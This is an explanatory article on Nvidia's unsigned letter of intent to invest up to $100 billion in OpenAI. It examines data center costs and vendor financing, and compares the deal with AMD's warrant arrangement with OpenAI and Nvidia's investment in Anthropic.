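# Nvidia's $100 billion plan to invest in OpenAI, and its retreat from it

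## How OpenAI depends on Nvidia, and how AI data centers are paid for

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the processors that run artificial intelligence. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and is one of the largest users of those processors. In September 2025, the two companies announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The plan stalled, and Nvidia instead took a smaller stake, reported at $30 billion, and later guaranteed part of the cost of a data center that OpenAI will lease in Ohio. Critics call such deals circular financing, because a supplier funds a customer that may spend the money on the supplier's products. Judging these deals requires knowing how the two companies came to need each other, what an AI data center costs, and how reliable a promise between companies is before they sign a contract.

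Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip originally built for video games that performs many simple calculations at once. Training a language model takes enormous numbers of these calculations, and so does running it for users, which engineers call inference. Nvidia sells GPUs in complete systems that include networking and software. In the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. Its profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

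OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges businesses and software developers to use its models. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI put its revenue at $2 billion a month and described access to "compute", or computing capacity, as "the strategic advantage that compounds across the entire system". More processors allow OpenAI to train better models and serve more people, and when it has too few, it has to turn work away.

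Nvidia has made most of those processors, though OpenAI has often rented them. OpenAI uses two generations of Nvidia systems, Hopper and Blackwell, through the cloud services of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest ever private tech funding round*. When OpenAI rents chips this way, the cloud company is Nvidia's direct customer, and OpenAI pays for the chips indirectly through its rent.

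OpenAI has alternatives to Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 RTÉ reported that OpenAI was developing a cheaper substitute with the designer Broadcom and the manufacturer TSMC. In 2026 OpenAI also committed to use at least two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. But switching is slow and expensive, partly because developers would have to rework the large amount of software they have written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Nvidia depends much less on OpenAI. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, told investors in November 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts trillions in AI infrastructure spending*).

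### From a donated computer to a $100 million investment

Nvidia's relationship with OpenAI began in April 2016, when Elon Musk, then a funder of OpenAI, emailed Huang to ask whether the group could buy an early unit of the DGX-1, a machine Nvidia had designed for AI research. Huang promised it one of the first, according to correspondence published by Internal Tech Emails (2026). OpenAI was then a small nonprofit. Nvidia gave it the machine for free, and Huang took it to OpenAI's San Francisco office that August (Vanian, 2016, *Elon Musk's Artificial Intelligence Project Just Got a Free Supercomputer*). The list price was $129,000. In April 2024 Huang also delivered the first DGX H200, a much later model, to OpenAI, as Ben's Bites noted.

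Nvidia first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, as part of a $6.6 billion funding round at a post-money valuation (the company's value including the new money) of $157 billion. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital led the round with $1.3 billion and Microsoft added about $750 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in funds at $157-billion valuation* (2024), which named Nvidia among the other investors without giving an amount. Goldman, citing the data firm PitchBook, described the entire $6.6 billion as Nvidia's investment, which cannot be right given the other investors' contributions.

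The better figure is about $100 million, or 1.5% of the round. NDTV's *Nvidia Discusses Joining OpenAI's Latest Funding Round*, carrying a Bloomberg report from that August, said Nvidia was discussing investing that amount, and *Nvidia's AI empire* (2025) said it reportedly did. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources or earlier reporting, so the figure is probable but not certain. The investors received convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on agreed conditions, and the deal depended on OpenAI becoming a for-profit company, as Hu reported for Reuters. PitchBook's data show no Nvidia money in OpenAI's next round, the $40 billion round of March 2025. If the $100 million figure is correct, the plan of September 2025 was up to a thousand times Nvidia's total known earlier investment in OpenAI.

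### What a gigawatt is, and what it costs

Companies measure large data centers by the electricity they draw, because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear power plant. The first five AI data centers of that size were due to start up in 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

A gigawatt of data center capacity can mean the power supplied to the whole site or only the power used by its computing equipment. The difference goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that at peak load a site needs about 1.4 watts for every watt its computing equipment uses. A site with a one-gigawatt supply therefore has roughly 0.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. The GPUs get only about 0.4 gigawatts of that, and other processors, storage and network switches use the rest. If a company announces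 ten gigawatts without saying which meaning it intends, the second could imply about 40% more chips than the first.

The cost of an AI data center has two parts. One is the computers, and the other is what the industry calls "land, power and shell", meaning the site, its electricity supply and the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the typical total at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

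The brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion, while Nvidia had given investors a figure of $50 to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's explanation was that Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. A more recent estimate from Foxconn, which assembles servers, gives that explanation some support. It puts the cost at up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn's 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each come to about $32 billion, so the computers make up roughly two thirds of the cost in its estimate too. Electricity costs far less, at $1.3 billion a year.

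A data center's building can last for decades, but its GPUs face competition from better ones within a year or two. Epoch AI accounts for this difference in its model of a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment. It converts each purchase price into a yearly cost using a capital recovery factor, which is the fixed annual payment that repays one dollar, with a return on the capital, over the life of the asset. For a rate of return r and a life of n years, the factor is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year and $1 billion of buildings costs $130 million a year.

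The whole data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs. That rises to about $13 billion if the computers last only three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. Nobody yet knows whether the newest chips will last closer to three years or seven, so whoever pays for them is taking a risk.

### Why AI companies struggle to borrow the money

When OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion a month, a full year of it would have covered little more than half the cost of one gigawatt of data center capacity, by Epoch AI's figure, even if the company spent nothing on salaries or other expenses. Revenue has grown since, but this gap explains why OpenAI needs outside funding.

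Borrowing the money is hard for a company that spends more than it earns, however fast it grows. Rating agencies grade companies on how likely they are to repay, and such a company rarely qualifies as "investment grade", the upper part of the scale. Insurers and pension funds, which hold much of the world's long-term debt, often have rules that keep them mostly to investment-grade debt. A lender collects the same interest whether the borrower does well or spectacularly well, so growth is worth less to a lender than to a shareholder. Lenders care about the bad case, in which a young company runs out of investors willing to cover its losses.

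A developer usually pays for land, power and shell by borrowing against the rent it expects. This is difficult for OpenAI's data centers because lenders want a tenant they can trust to pay for fifteen or twenty years, and ChatGPT has existed for only four. The computers are hard to finance because they are risky collateral. A lender can seize the chips if the borrower defaults, but they lose value quickly, and a slump in demand for AI could ruin both the borrower and the chips' resale price.

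Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a statement about the Ohio site, makes much the same diagnosis. It says leading AI developers are growing faster than "their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support", whereas the biggest cloud companies can secure sites by themselves. Nvidia published this to justify its own guarantee, so it had a strong reason to stress the problem, but the problem still looks real. Even the cloud companies are under financial strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year.

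Nvidia made $65 billion of profit in a single quarter, so it has plenty of cash, and it clearly benefits when its customers build data centers.

### How a supplier can help, and what it stands to lose

Vendor financing is when a supplier lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts. The practice is old and often unremarkable, and car makers do it every day. The risk depends heavily on the form it takes. In the invented examples below, the supplier is a "chipmaker" and the customer is a "lab".

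**Buying shares.** Suppose the chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in the lab, and the lab spends the money on the chipmaker's processors, which cost $2.5 billion to make, a margin close to Nvidia's own. If the lab then fails, its creditors are paid before its shareholders, and the chipmaker's shares are worth nothing. The chipmaker's cash loss is smaller than $10 billion, because it got that money back when the lab bought the chips. It loses the $2.5 billion it spent making them, plus any profit it gave up by not selling them to someone else. In a shortage, when other buyers are waiting, that lost profit could bring the total close to $10 billion. The lab's lenders are better off than if the chipmaker had made a loan, because they don't have to share what is left with it. If the lab thrives, the chipmaker owns part of it, which a lease or a guarantee would not provide.

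When **leasing chips**, the chipmaker keeps ownership of the same processors and rents them to the lab for five years at $2.5 billion a year. If the lab fails after two years, it has paid $5 billion. The chipmaker loses the remaining $7.5 billion of rent but takes its chips back, and might find another user who will pay $3 billion to use them for the rest of their useful life. It would then have collected $8 billion on chips it could have sold for $10 billion at the start. The lab's other creditors cannot claim the chips. Often a separate company borrows money, buys the chips and leases them out. The chipmaker then gets its full price on the first day, and the separate company's owners and lenders bear the loss, including the chipmaker if it has invested in that company.

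**Guaranteeing obligations.** A developer builds a data center and leases it to the lab for twenty years at $1 billion a year. The developer's lenders do not trust the lab, so the chipmaker promises to cover up to $6 billion of missed rent. This is credit support, also called a backstop. No money changes hands on the day of signing, and if the lab always pays, none ever does. Suppose the lab fails after five years:

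- If the site stands empty for two years and a new tenant then takes it at $800 million a year, the chipmaker pays $2 billion for the empty years and $200 million for each of the remaining thirteen. Its bill is $4.6 billion, and the developer loses nothing.
- If no tenant ever comes, the chipmaker pays its full $6 billion, and the developer and its lenders lose the other $9 billion of rent.

A guarantor can also sign a residual value guaranty, which is a promise to pay the difference if the property sells for less than an agreed value. If the agreed value is $8 billion and the site sells for $5 billion, the guarantor pays $3 billion.

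A guarantee costs the supplier little at first. But if a large customer fails, the supplier has to pay at a time when its own sales are probably falling too.

### Letters of intent, contracts and filings

Large deals commonly begin with a letter of intent, which states what two parties plan to agree. A few of its clauses may be binding, typically those on confidentiality, but the commercial terms, such as price, quantities and dates, usually are not. Those terms become enforceable when the parties sign a contract called the definitive agreement. The wording of an announcement often indicates which of the two documents exists. In its press release on the OpenAI plan, Nvidia (2025) wrote that it "intends to invest" and that the companies looked forward to "finalizing the details".

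Investors can check such announcements against the reports that companies listed in the United States must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. The 10-K is the annual report, with audited accounts and a long list of risks. The 10-Q is a shorter report with unaudited accounts, which a company files after each of the first three quarters of its fiscal year. Misleading statements in either report can bring legal penalties, so lawyers review the wording closely, and a change from one quarter to the next can be informative.

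An 8-K reports a single event, generally within four business days, and its numbered items identify the kind of event. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists Nvidia's 8-K of 17 November 2026 under item 2.02, for financial results, and item 9.01, for attached documents. Item 1.01 is for signing a material definitive agreement outside the ordinary course of business. A nonbinding letter of intent does not trigger item 1.01, whatever the amount.

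These rules cover Nvidia but did not cover OpenAI when the companies announced their plan, because OpenAI was privately owned. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), a procedure that lets the regulator review a company's accounts before the public sees them. The public record of the period in which the $100 billion plan arose and stalled therefore consists largely of Nvidia's filings, the two companies' statements and what unnamed sources told journalists.

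## The September 2025 letter of intent, and Nvidia's warnings that nothing was signed

Nvidia and OpenAI announced their plan on 22 September 2025, in a short statement that both companies published. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or millions of GPUs, and Nvidia would help pay for them by buying shares in OpenAI. The companies had signed a letter of intent but not a definitive agreement, and Nvidia told investors so three times in the next ten weeks.

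### What the statement promised

Nearly every phrase about money in the statement has a qualifier. Nvidia wrote that it "intends to invest up to $100 billion". "Intends" let Nvidia change its mind without breaking a promise, and "up to" allowed any sum from nothing to $100 billion. OpenAI's side of the plan did have a minimum, because the 10 gigawatts were qualified with "at least".

The money was to arrive "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". The statement does not define "deployed", which could mean that the systems are on site or that they are running. It also refers in one sentence to 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and in another to 10 gigawatts of data centers containing them. By Epoch AI's ratio, 10 gigawatts of systems would take about 40% more chips than 10 gigawatts of data centers.

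The announcement gave a date for only the first of the ten gigawatts. Its summary says this gigawatt "will be deployed" in the second half of 2026 on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, but further down the first phase is only "targeted to come online" then. The companies did not state a share price or a penalty for pulling out. They expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks", the only deadline an outsider could check before the end of 2025.

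The statement closes with a legal notice about forecasts. American securities law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, called a "safe harbor", if they label the forecasts and warn of the risks. Such notices are routine, but the first forecast Nvidia lists in this one is its own intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia also said it had no obligation to update the forecasts unless the law required it, so investors could not count on a press release if the plan slipped.

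The terms may be thin because of how the plan came about. In *OpenAI Sells Its Stake to Win AI*, the technology blogger M.G. Siegler relayed a report by the business network CNBC that the plan grew largely out of one-on-one meetings between Huang and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI told Microsoft, its main shareholder and cloud provider, only a day before the signing. Two chief executives can agree on a headline number fairly quickly, but their lawyers and finance staff then have to work out the terms.

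### Ten billion dollars a gigawatt

The statement doesn't specify equal instalments, but later press reports did. On those terms, Nvidia would invest $10 billion for each gigawatt OpenAI deployed, up to a limit of $100 billion at 10 gigawatts.

If the companies signed a definitive agreement on the announced terms and OpenAI built only two gigawatts, Nvidia would invest $20 billion, a fifth of the headline figure. The letter alone did not oblige Nvidia to invest anything, even if OpenAI built all ten gigawatts.

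OpenAI would also have struggled to reach each instalment. Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs about $50 billion, according to *More questions than answers in Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI deal* (Nellis, 2025). With $10 billion from Nvidia, OpenAI would need another $40 billion for each gigawatt, or $400 billion for ten. OpenAI's executives told CNBC that they were preparing to borrow the rest, and called equity the most expensive way to fund data centers.

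So Nvidia would pay the full $100 billion only if OpenAI raised roughly four times as much elsewhere. Lenders already regarded OpenAI as a weak credit, and it would have to persuade them ten times. Even if the companies signed, the full amount was closer to a best case than to a forecast.

### What unnamed sources said about the first $10 billion

Reporters soon learned more about the terms, nearly all of it from unnamed sources. The accounts agree on several points. Nvidia would first invest $10 billion at a $500 billion valuation, which would give it about 2% of OpenAI. It would pay cash, as OpenAI's other investors did, and receive non-voting shares, a person close to OpenAI told Reuters, in a story RTÉ published as *Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI*. Those shares would have given Nvidia a claim on OpenAI's future value but no formal say in how the company spent the money.

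The accounts differ on when Nvidia would pay. Reuters reported that Nvidia would invest the first $10 billion once the two companies reached a definitive agreement for OpenAI to buy Nvidia's systems. CNBC's sources expected that investment within about a month of the companies finalizing the transaction. PYMNTS's *Nvidia to Invest Up to $100 Billion in OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia would pay when OpenAI deployed the first gigawatt, which is closer to the wording of the public statement.

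Payment on signing would have given OpenAI $10 billion before any Vera Rubin racks arrived, which it could have used to persuade lenders. If Nvidia paid only on deployment, OpenAI would have had to finance the first gigawatt itself and wait perhaps a year for the money. Payment on signing might also have kept Nvidia one instalment ahead of construction, so that it could have paid $30 billion instead of $20 billion by the time two gigawatts were finished.

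Reporters also disagreed about the price of the later shares. CNBC's sources described nine more rounds of $10 billion, each at OpenAI's valuation at the time. PYMNTS's summary of the Financial Times gives a "prevailing valuation of $500 billion" for the later rounds, which is ambiguous. Nellis listed the question as unanswered.

Nvidia's eventual stake depended on the valuation used in each round. If the post-money valuation were $500 billion every time, each $10 billion would buy 2% of OpenAI and shrink Nvidia's existing holding by 2%, so after ten rounds Nvidia would own 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If the valuation doubled to $1 trillion after the first round, each later payment would buy only 1%, and Nvidia would end with about 10.5%. Both figures would be lower if OpenAI also sold shares to others.

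It was also unclear whether OpenAI would buy the chips. The person who spoke to Reuters expected OpenAI to use Nvidia's cash to buy them. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies were discussing a lease instead, citing two people who had spoken to their executives. Leasing would cut OpenAI's costs by 10% to 15% and protect it from owning equipment that could soon be obsolete, according to Keegan's summary of that report, *Nvidia may lease its chips to OpenAI as part of deal*. CNBC wrote as though the companies had already settled on leasing.

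Leasing chips to OpenAI would have increased Nvidia's risk considerably, because a failure at OpenAI would have hurt Nvidia both as a shareholder and as the owner of the chips.

These reports are useful but fairly weak evidence. At least one of the sources was close to OpenAI, which benefited if people thought the money was nearly certain. The reports may disagree because of errors, but the companies probably had not yet decided.

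### The headlines and the share price

Many news organizations dropped the qualifiers. Fortune's *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described the company as "pledging" the money. Bloomberg's headline was *Nvidia, OpenAI Make $100 Billion Deal to Build Data Centers* (2025). The Jamaica Gleaner's *Nvidia to invest US$100b in OpenAI* (2025) omitted both "intends" and "up to" from its opening sentence. Even Nellis, whose article was about how much remained unsettled, wrote that Nvidia "has committed" to investing.

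All three stories mention the letter of intent below their headlines. The qualifiers were not hard to notice. Siegler titled a post that week "NVIDIA (Intends to) Invest (Up to) $100B in OpenAI (Over Time)".

The two chief executives encouraged the stronger reading. In a joint CNBC interview, Huang called the plan "the biggest AI infrastructure project in history". Nvidia repeated the line on its blog, just above the more cautious phrase "intends to invest". Huang said the 10 gigawatts equaled four to five million GPUs, as many as Nvidia would ship in all of 2025 and twice as many as the year before. He added that the investment was "additive to everything that's been announced and contracted". Li (2025) took this as a hint of business beyond Nvidia's forecasts.

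Investors welcomed the announcement. Nvidia's shares rose as much as 4.4% during the day, to a record, and closed up 3.93% at $183.61, according to Argaam's *US stocks close at record high backed by Nvidia gains*. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, gained only 0.44%, so the wider market's rise explains little of Nvidia's.

With about 24.3 billion shares outstanding, the rise added roughly $170 billion to Nvidia's market value, well above the $100 billion maximum it might have invested in OpenAI. Some investors may have mistaken the letter for a contract, but they may also have valued the fair chance that an unsigned plan would lead to millions of extra chip sales. One day's trading isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

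Oracle's shares rose about 6%, though it was not a party to the letter. OpenAI had signed very large contracts for Oracle's cloud services, and the rating agency Moody's had questioned whether OpenAI could pay for them. Nvidia's money, if it came, would make payment more likely. Some analysts were less comfortable, including Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein, who told Reuters that the plan would feed existing worries about "circular" deals.

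### What Nvidia told the regulator in November

Nvidia's next quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2025), covers the quarter in which it signed the letter. Nvidia published it on 19 November 2025, eight weeks after the announcement, and the wording was weaker. Nvidia had written in September that it "intends to invest", but the report described "a letter of intent with an opportunity to invest in OpenAI", suggesting that Nvidia could decline.

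Nvidia gave its plainest warning in the section on risk factors, where it wrote that "there is no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" on the OpenAI opportunity, or that any investment would be completed on the expected terms, "if at all". It added that the timing and size of its investments would depend partly on whether its partners built their data centers, and that its available cash might limit those investments.

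This passage alone is modest evidence of doubt. Lawyers write risk factors to protect the company, and they warn about nearly everything. Nvidia included some of the same cautions about its $5 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel and an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the OpenAI competitor that makes the Claude models.

The note on commitments in Nvidia's accounts is stronger evidence. Nvidia had to state in it how much it had promised to invest in other companies. The total on 26 October 2025 was $6.5 billion, including the $5 billion for Intel. It could not have been so low if Nvidia had been bound to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, or even the first $10 billion.

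Nvidia mentioned OpenAI in the next sentence of the note, separately from the total and without an amount. The note then said that Nvidia had "entered into an agreement" in November to invest in Anthropic, subject to closing conditions. Nvidia's larger and earlier plan with OpenAI was still at the letter-of-intent stage.

Nvidia's accounts show that it had $60.6 billion in cash and securities at the end of October, and that its operations had produced $66.5 billion in nine months. It could have afforded $100 billion over several years, though not all at once. But in those nine months it had spent only $4.7 billion on shares in private companies, less than half of the planned first OpenAI instalment.

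The filing also suggests that OpenAI was already an important source of Nvidia's sales, apart from the new plan. Nvidia estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. It did not name the company, but OpenAI used the same description for itself in the September statement, so there is little doubt that Nvidia meant OpenAI.

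The press quickly noticed the warning. Newsio's *Nvidia says there's no assurance of final agreement with OpenAI* (2025), which carried a CNBC story, contrasted the sentence in Nvidia's risk factors with the September announcement and pointed out how far that announcement was from a contract.

### Two tones on the same afternoon

On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 19 November, finance chief Colette Kress used language close to the filing's. She said Nvidia was "working on" a partnership to help OpenAI deploy at least 10 gigawatts and had "the opportunity to invest". The two companies were "working toward a definitive agreement", and Nvidia would meanwhile keep serving OpenAI through its cloud partners "for the foreseeable future".

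Huang sounded much more certain. Asked how Nvidia chooses its investments, he described OpenAI as a company Nvidia already partly owned, called it a "once-in-a-generation company" and said he expected the investment "to translate to extraordinary returns". Nvidia did in fact own a small stake, which it had held since October 2024. But Huang did not distinguish that stake from the far larger one under discussion, and a listener could easily have thought Nvidia had already made the new investment. Kress and the filing were a better guide to what Nvidia had signed.

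### Kress on 2 December, and the $500 billion that left OpenAI out

Two weeks later, Kress appeared at a technology conference held by the bank UBS in Scottsdale, Arizona. Asked how much of the 10 gigawatts was locked in, Kress answered, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement", as Roytburg reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed* (2025). Ten weeks earlier, the companies had promised to finalize the details in the coming weeks. Kress said they were working on an agreement and described the relationship as "a very strong partnership".

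Kress also explained how the plan related to Nvidia's forecast of $500 billion in revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin systems between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026. Journalists often called this sum Nvidia's bookings, but on the November call Kress used the looser term "visibility". About $150 billion of the total had already shipped when Nvidia first gave the figure.

Kress said the $500 billion did not include anything the two companies were still negotiating under the new plan, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CFO says chipmaker yet to finalize $100 billion OpenAI deal* (2025). Chips sold under a final agreement would add to that total.

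The forecast could still include business from OpenAI, because OpenAI was using Nvidia's chips through cloud companies, whose purchases would normally count. Nvidia left out the direct arrangement in the letter, under which OpenAI would get systems from Nvidia for its own data centers. Kress told the conference that OpenAI "does want to go direct", but the agreement for that was still unfinished.

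The omission is more significant because the first gigawatt was due in less than a year. The companies had planned to deploy it in the second half of 2026, inside the period that the forecast covered. On the November call, Huang had put Nvidia's share of a gigawatt at around $30 billion for Blackwell systems and probably more for Rubin. A gigawatt delivered on schedule could therefore have added 6% or more to the $500 billion forecast.

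An innocent explanation is that a cautious finance department leaves out sales that have no contract, however likely they seem. Kress had also told analysts in November that the total would grow. Her account fits what Huang had told CNBC in September, that the plan was "additive" to everything Nvidia had contracted. Many listeners heard a promise of extra sales, but the remark also implied that those sales were not under contract, as Kress's answer made clear.

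Investors seemed untroubled by the news. Reuters reported that Nvidia's shares were up 2.6% that day. The forecast did not depend on the letter, and any OpenAI agreement would add to it. That was reassuring about Nvidia's sales through 2026, but it didn't help anyone who had bought the shares in September because of the 10 gigawatts.

### What a reader could have known by the end of 2025

The main facts were public well before The Wall Street Journal's report of January 2026. The filing and Kress's remarks showed that Nvidia had no obligation to invest the $100 billion, had left the plan out of its revenue forecast, and had missed its own loose timetable. The sensible way to value the plan was as an option that either company could let lapse.

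It was much harder to tell whether the talks were in trouble. They could have been slow simply because the companies had to settle who would own the chips, when Nvidia would pay and at what price, for a project whose full cost might reach $500 billion. OpenAI was also still changing its legal structure when it signed the letter, and Nellis could not establish whether Nvidia's investment depended on that change.

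Nvidia's shift from "intends" to the weaker "opportunity" and the speed with which it had reached an agreement with Anthropic pointed the other way, but neither was conclusive. The Anthropic investment was a tenth of the size, and a lawyer might have chosen "opportunity" because it was accurate.

The Journal's report covered the reasons for the delay and Huang's private opinion of OpenAI, neither of which appeared in Nvidia's disclosures. Its unnamed sources described the talks as largely stalled. OpenAI had hoped to complete the deal within a few weeks of the September announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI appears unlikely*.

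## Two other deals of autumn 2025: AMD with OpenAI, and Nvidia with Anthropic

While Nvidia and OpenAI were still negotiating, each signed a deal with a rival of the other. On 5 October 2025, less than two weeks after announcing the Nvidia letter, OpenAI contracted to buy processors from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. In November, Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic. Both deals addressed the problem behind the letter, that AI labs want more computing than they can easily pay for, but they divided the cost and risk differently.

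### Six gigawatts and 160 million shares

AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with up to six gigawatts of its Instinct GPUs. The first gigawatt, of the MI450 series, was due in the second half of 2026, when Nvidia's first gigawatt was also planned. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares later at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them. AMD did not lend OpenAI money or buy OpenAI shares.

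AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports the deal under item 1.01, the heading for material definitive agreements. The finance chiefs, Jean Hu at AMD and Sarah Friar at OpenAI, signed the warrant, and AMD attached a copy. But the contract is much firmer about the first gigawatt than about the other five. AMD described OpenAI's purchase of the first as "a binding commitment" but did not describe the rest that way. It was relying on the warrant to keep OpenAI buying the other five.

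OpenAI earns the right to the shares in tranches, as each one vests. The first tranche vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and OpenAI earns all 160 million shares only if it buys all six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the last tranche. The stock closed at $164.67 on the Friday before the announcement, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*. Even after a tranche vests, OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can take the shares. AMD blacked out the detailed schedule in the public copy, so outsiders don't know how many tranches there are or how large each one is.

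OpenAI does not have to buy the chips itself, because purchases by approved third parties also count. This matters because OpenAI rents so much of its computing. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for six years. If AMD has approved TensorWave as a purchaser, those chips bring OpenAI closer to its next tranche.

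### How the warrant works as a discount

AMD and OpenAI agree in the warrant to treat it for tax purposes as "a sales discount or allowance". It also works like one economically, except that the size of the discount depends on AMD's share price.

Suppose AMD charges $20 billion for a gigawatt of systems and releases a sixth of the shares, about 26.7 million, with each gigawatt. Both numbers are invented, because the real ones are secret. OpenAI pays the full $20 billion, receives its shares and sells them:

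- If AMD trades at $200, the shares fetch $5.3 billion, and the gigawatt has really cost OpenAI $14.7 billion.
- At $484, roughly where AMD closed on 3 November 2026, they fetch $12.9 billion and the net cost is $7.1 billion.
- At $600 they fetch $16 billion, and OpenAI has paid only $4 billion for a gigawatt of processors.

The $20 billion is a guess, but probably a reasonable one. AMD's management expected well over $100 billion of revenue from the agreement, according to VectorShift, which works out at more than $17 billion a gigawatt. AMD (2026) later predicted "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" from a similar deal with Meta. All 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion at $600 each, so in the best case OpenAI could recover much of what it had spent.

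OpenAI can acquire the shares without paying cash through a "cashless exercise", in which it gives up a few of them instead. It then receives X = Y(A − B)/A shares, where Y is the number it claims, A is the market price and B is the one-cent purchase price. If it claimed all 160 million at a market price of $600, it would give up about 2,700 shares.

AMD's other shareholders bear the cost of the discount, because new shares reduce their percentage of the company. AMD had 1.62 billion shares before the deal, according to RTÉ. The warrant shares equal 9.9% of that total, which headlines rounded to a "10% stake", but they would make up 9% of AMD once issued. If the share price reached $600, existing shareholders would have little reason to complain, because their own shares would be worth $972 billion, up from $267 billion before the announcement.

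AMD's shares were up 28% at midday on the day the deal was announced, according to *AMD stock jumps on OpenAI deal* (Goldman, 2025). The rise added about $75 billion to the company's value, more than twice what the warrant shares would have been worth at the new price.

The arrangement's weakness for OpenAI is its timing. The discount is largest when AMD's shares are high, which is probably when investors are keen on AI and OpenAI can raise money anyway. In a slump, AMD's shares would miss the price targets, the later tranches would not vest, and OpenAI would pay full price. OpenAI also has to finance the first gigawatt before it receives any shares. Nvidia's plan offered cash for each gigawatt regardless of Nvidia's share price, possibly with $10 billion of it on signing.

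AMD had begun shipping the MI450, but none of the shares in OpenAI's warrant had vested by 26 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). The $1.1 billion in the title is a noncash charge covering both OpenAI's warrant and an equally large one that AMD gave Meta in February 2026.

AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, mainly according to its own share price, so its reported costs rise when that price rises. Colliander (2026) reported in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* that Hu expects these revaluations to grow, and that AMD plans to say more during 2027 about when the new shares will start to dilute existing holders.

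### Up to $15 billion for Anthropic

Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic announced their deal on 18 November 2025. According to their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2025), Nvidia was "committing to invest" up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to contract for up to a gigawatt more. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems would provide the computing. The combined investment of up to $15 billion (Axios, *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia*, 2025) was at most half of what Anthropic had committed to spend on Azure.

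The word "committing" in the Anthropic announcement is stronger than "intends" in the OpenAI one, though both announcements qualified the sums with "up to". Nvidia's November filing showed that it had signed an agreement with Anthropic but did not have to pay until the closing conditions were met.

Anthropic seems to have received at least part of the money. When it announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it said the round included a portion of the Microsoft and Nvidia investments. It did not say how much came from each company, so the announcement does not show whether Nvidia paid close to its full $10 billion.

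Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic for up to a gigawatt, much the same rate as in the OpenAI letter. But the deal did not depend on a young company building ten gigawatts of data centers, which may be why Nvidia could sign it sooner.

### The three arrangements compared

| | Nvidia and OpenAI (September) | AMD and OpenAI (October) | Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic (November) |
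|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed?** | Letter of intent only | Yes, with a binding order for one gigawatt of the six | Yes, but Nvidia's investment was subject to closing conditions |
| **Who pays whom?** | Nvidia would pay OpenAI for shares, and OpenAI would buy or lease Nvidia's systems | OpenAI or its cloud suppliers pay AMD for chips, and AMD gives OpenAI nearly free shares | Nvidia and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, which pays Microsoft for computing on Nvidia systems |
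| **What triggers payment?** | Each gigawatt that OpenAI deploys | Chip purchases and AMD's share price | The closing of the investment, with no instalments per gigawatt in the announcement |
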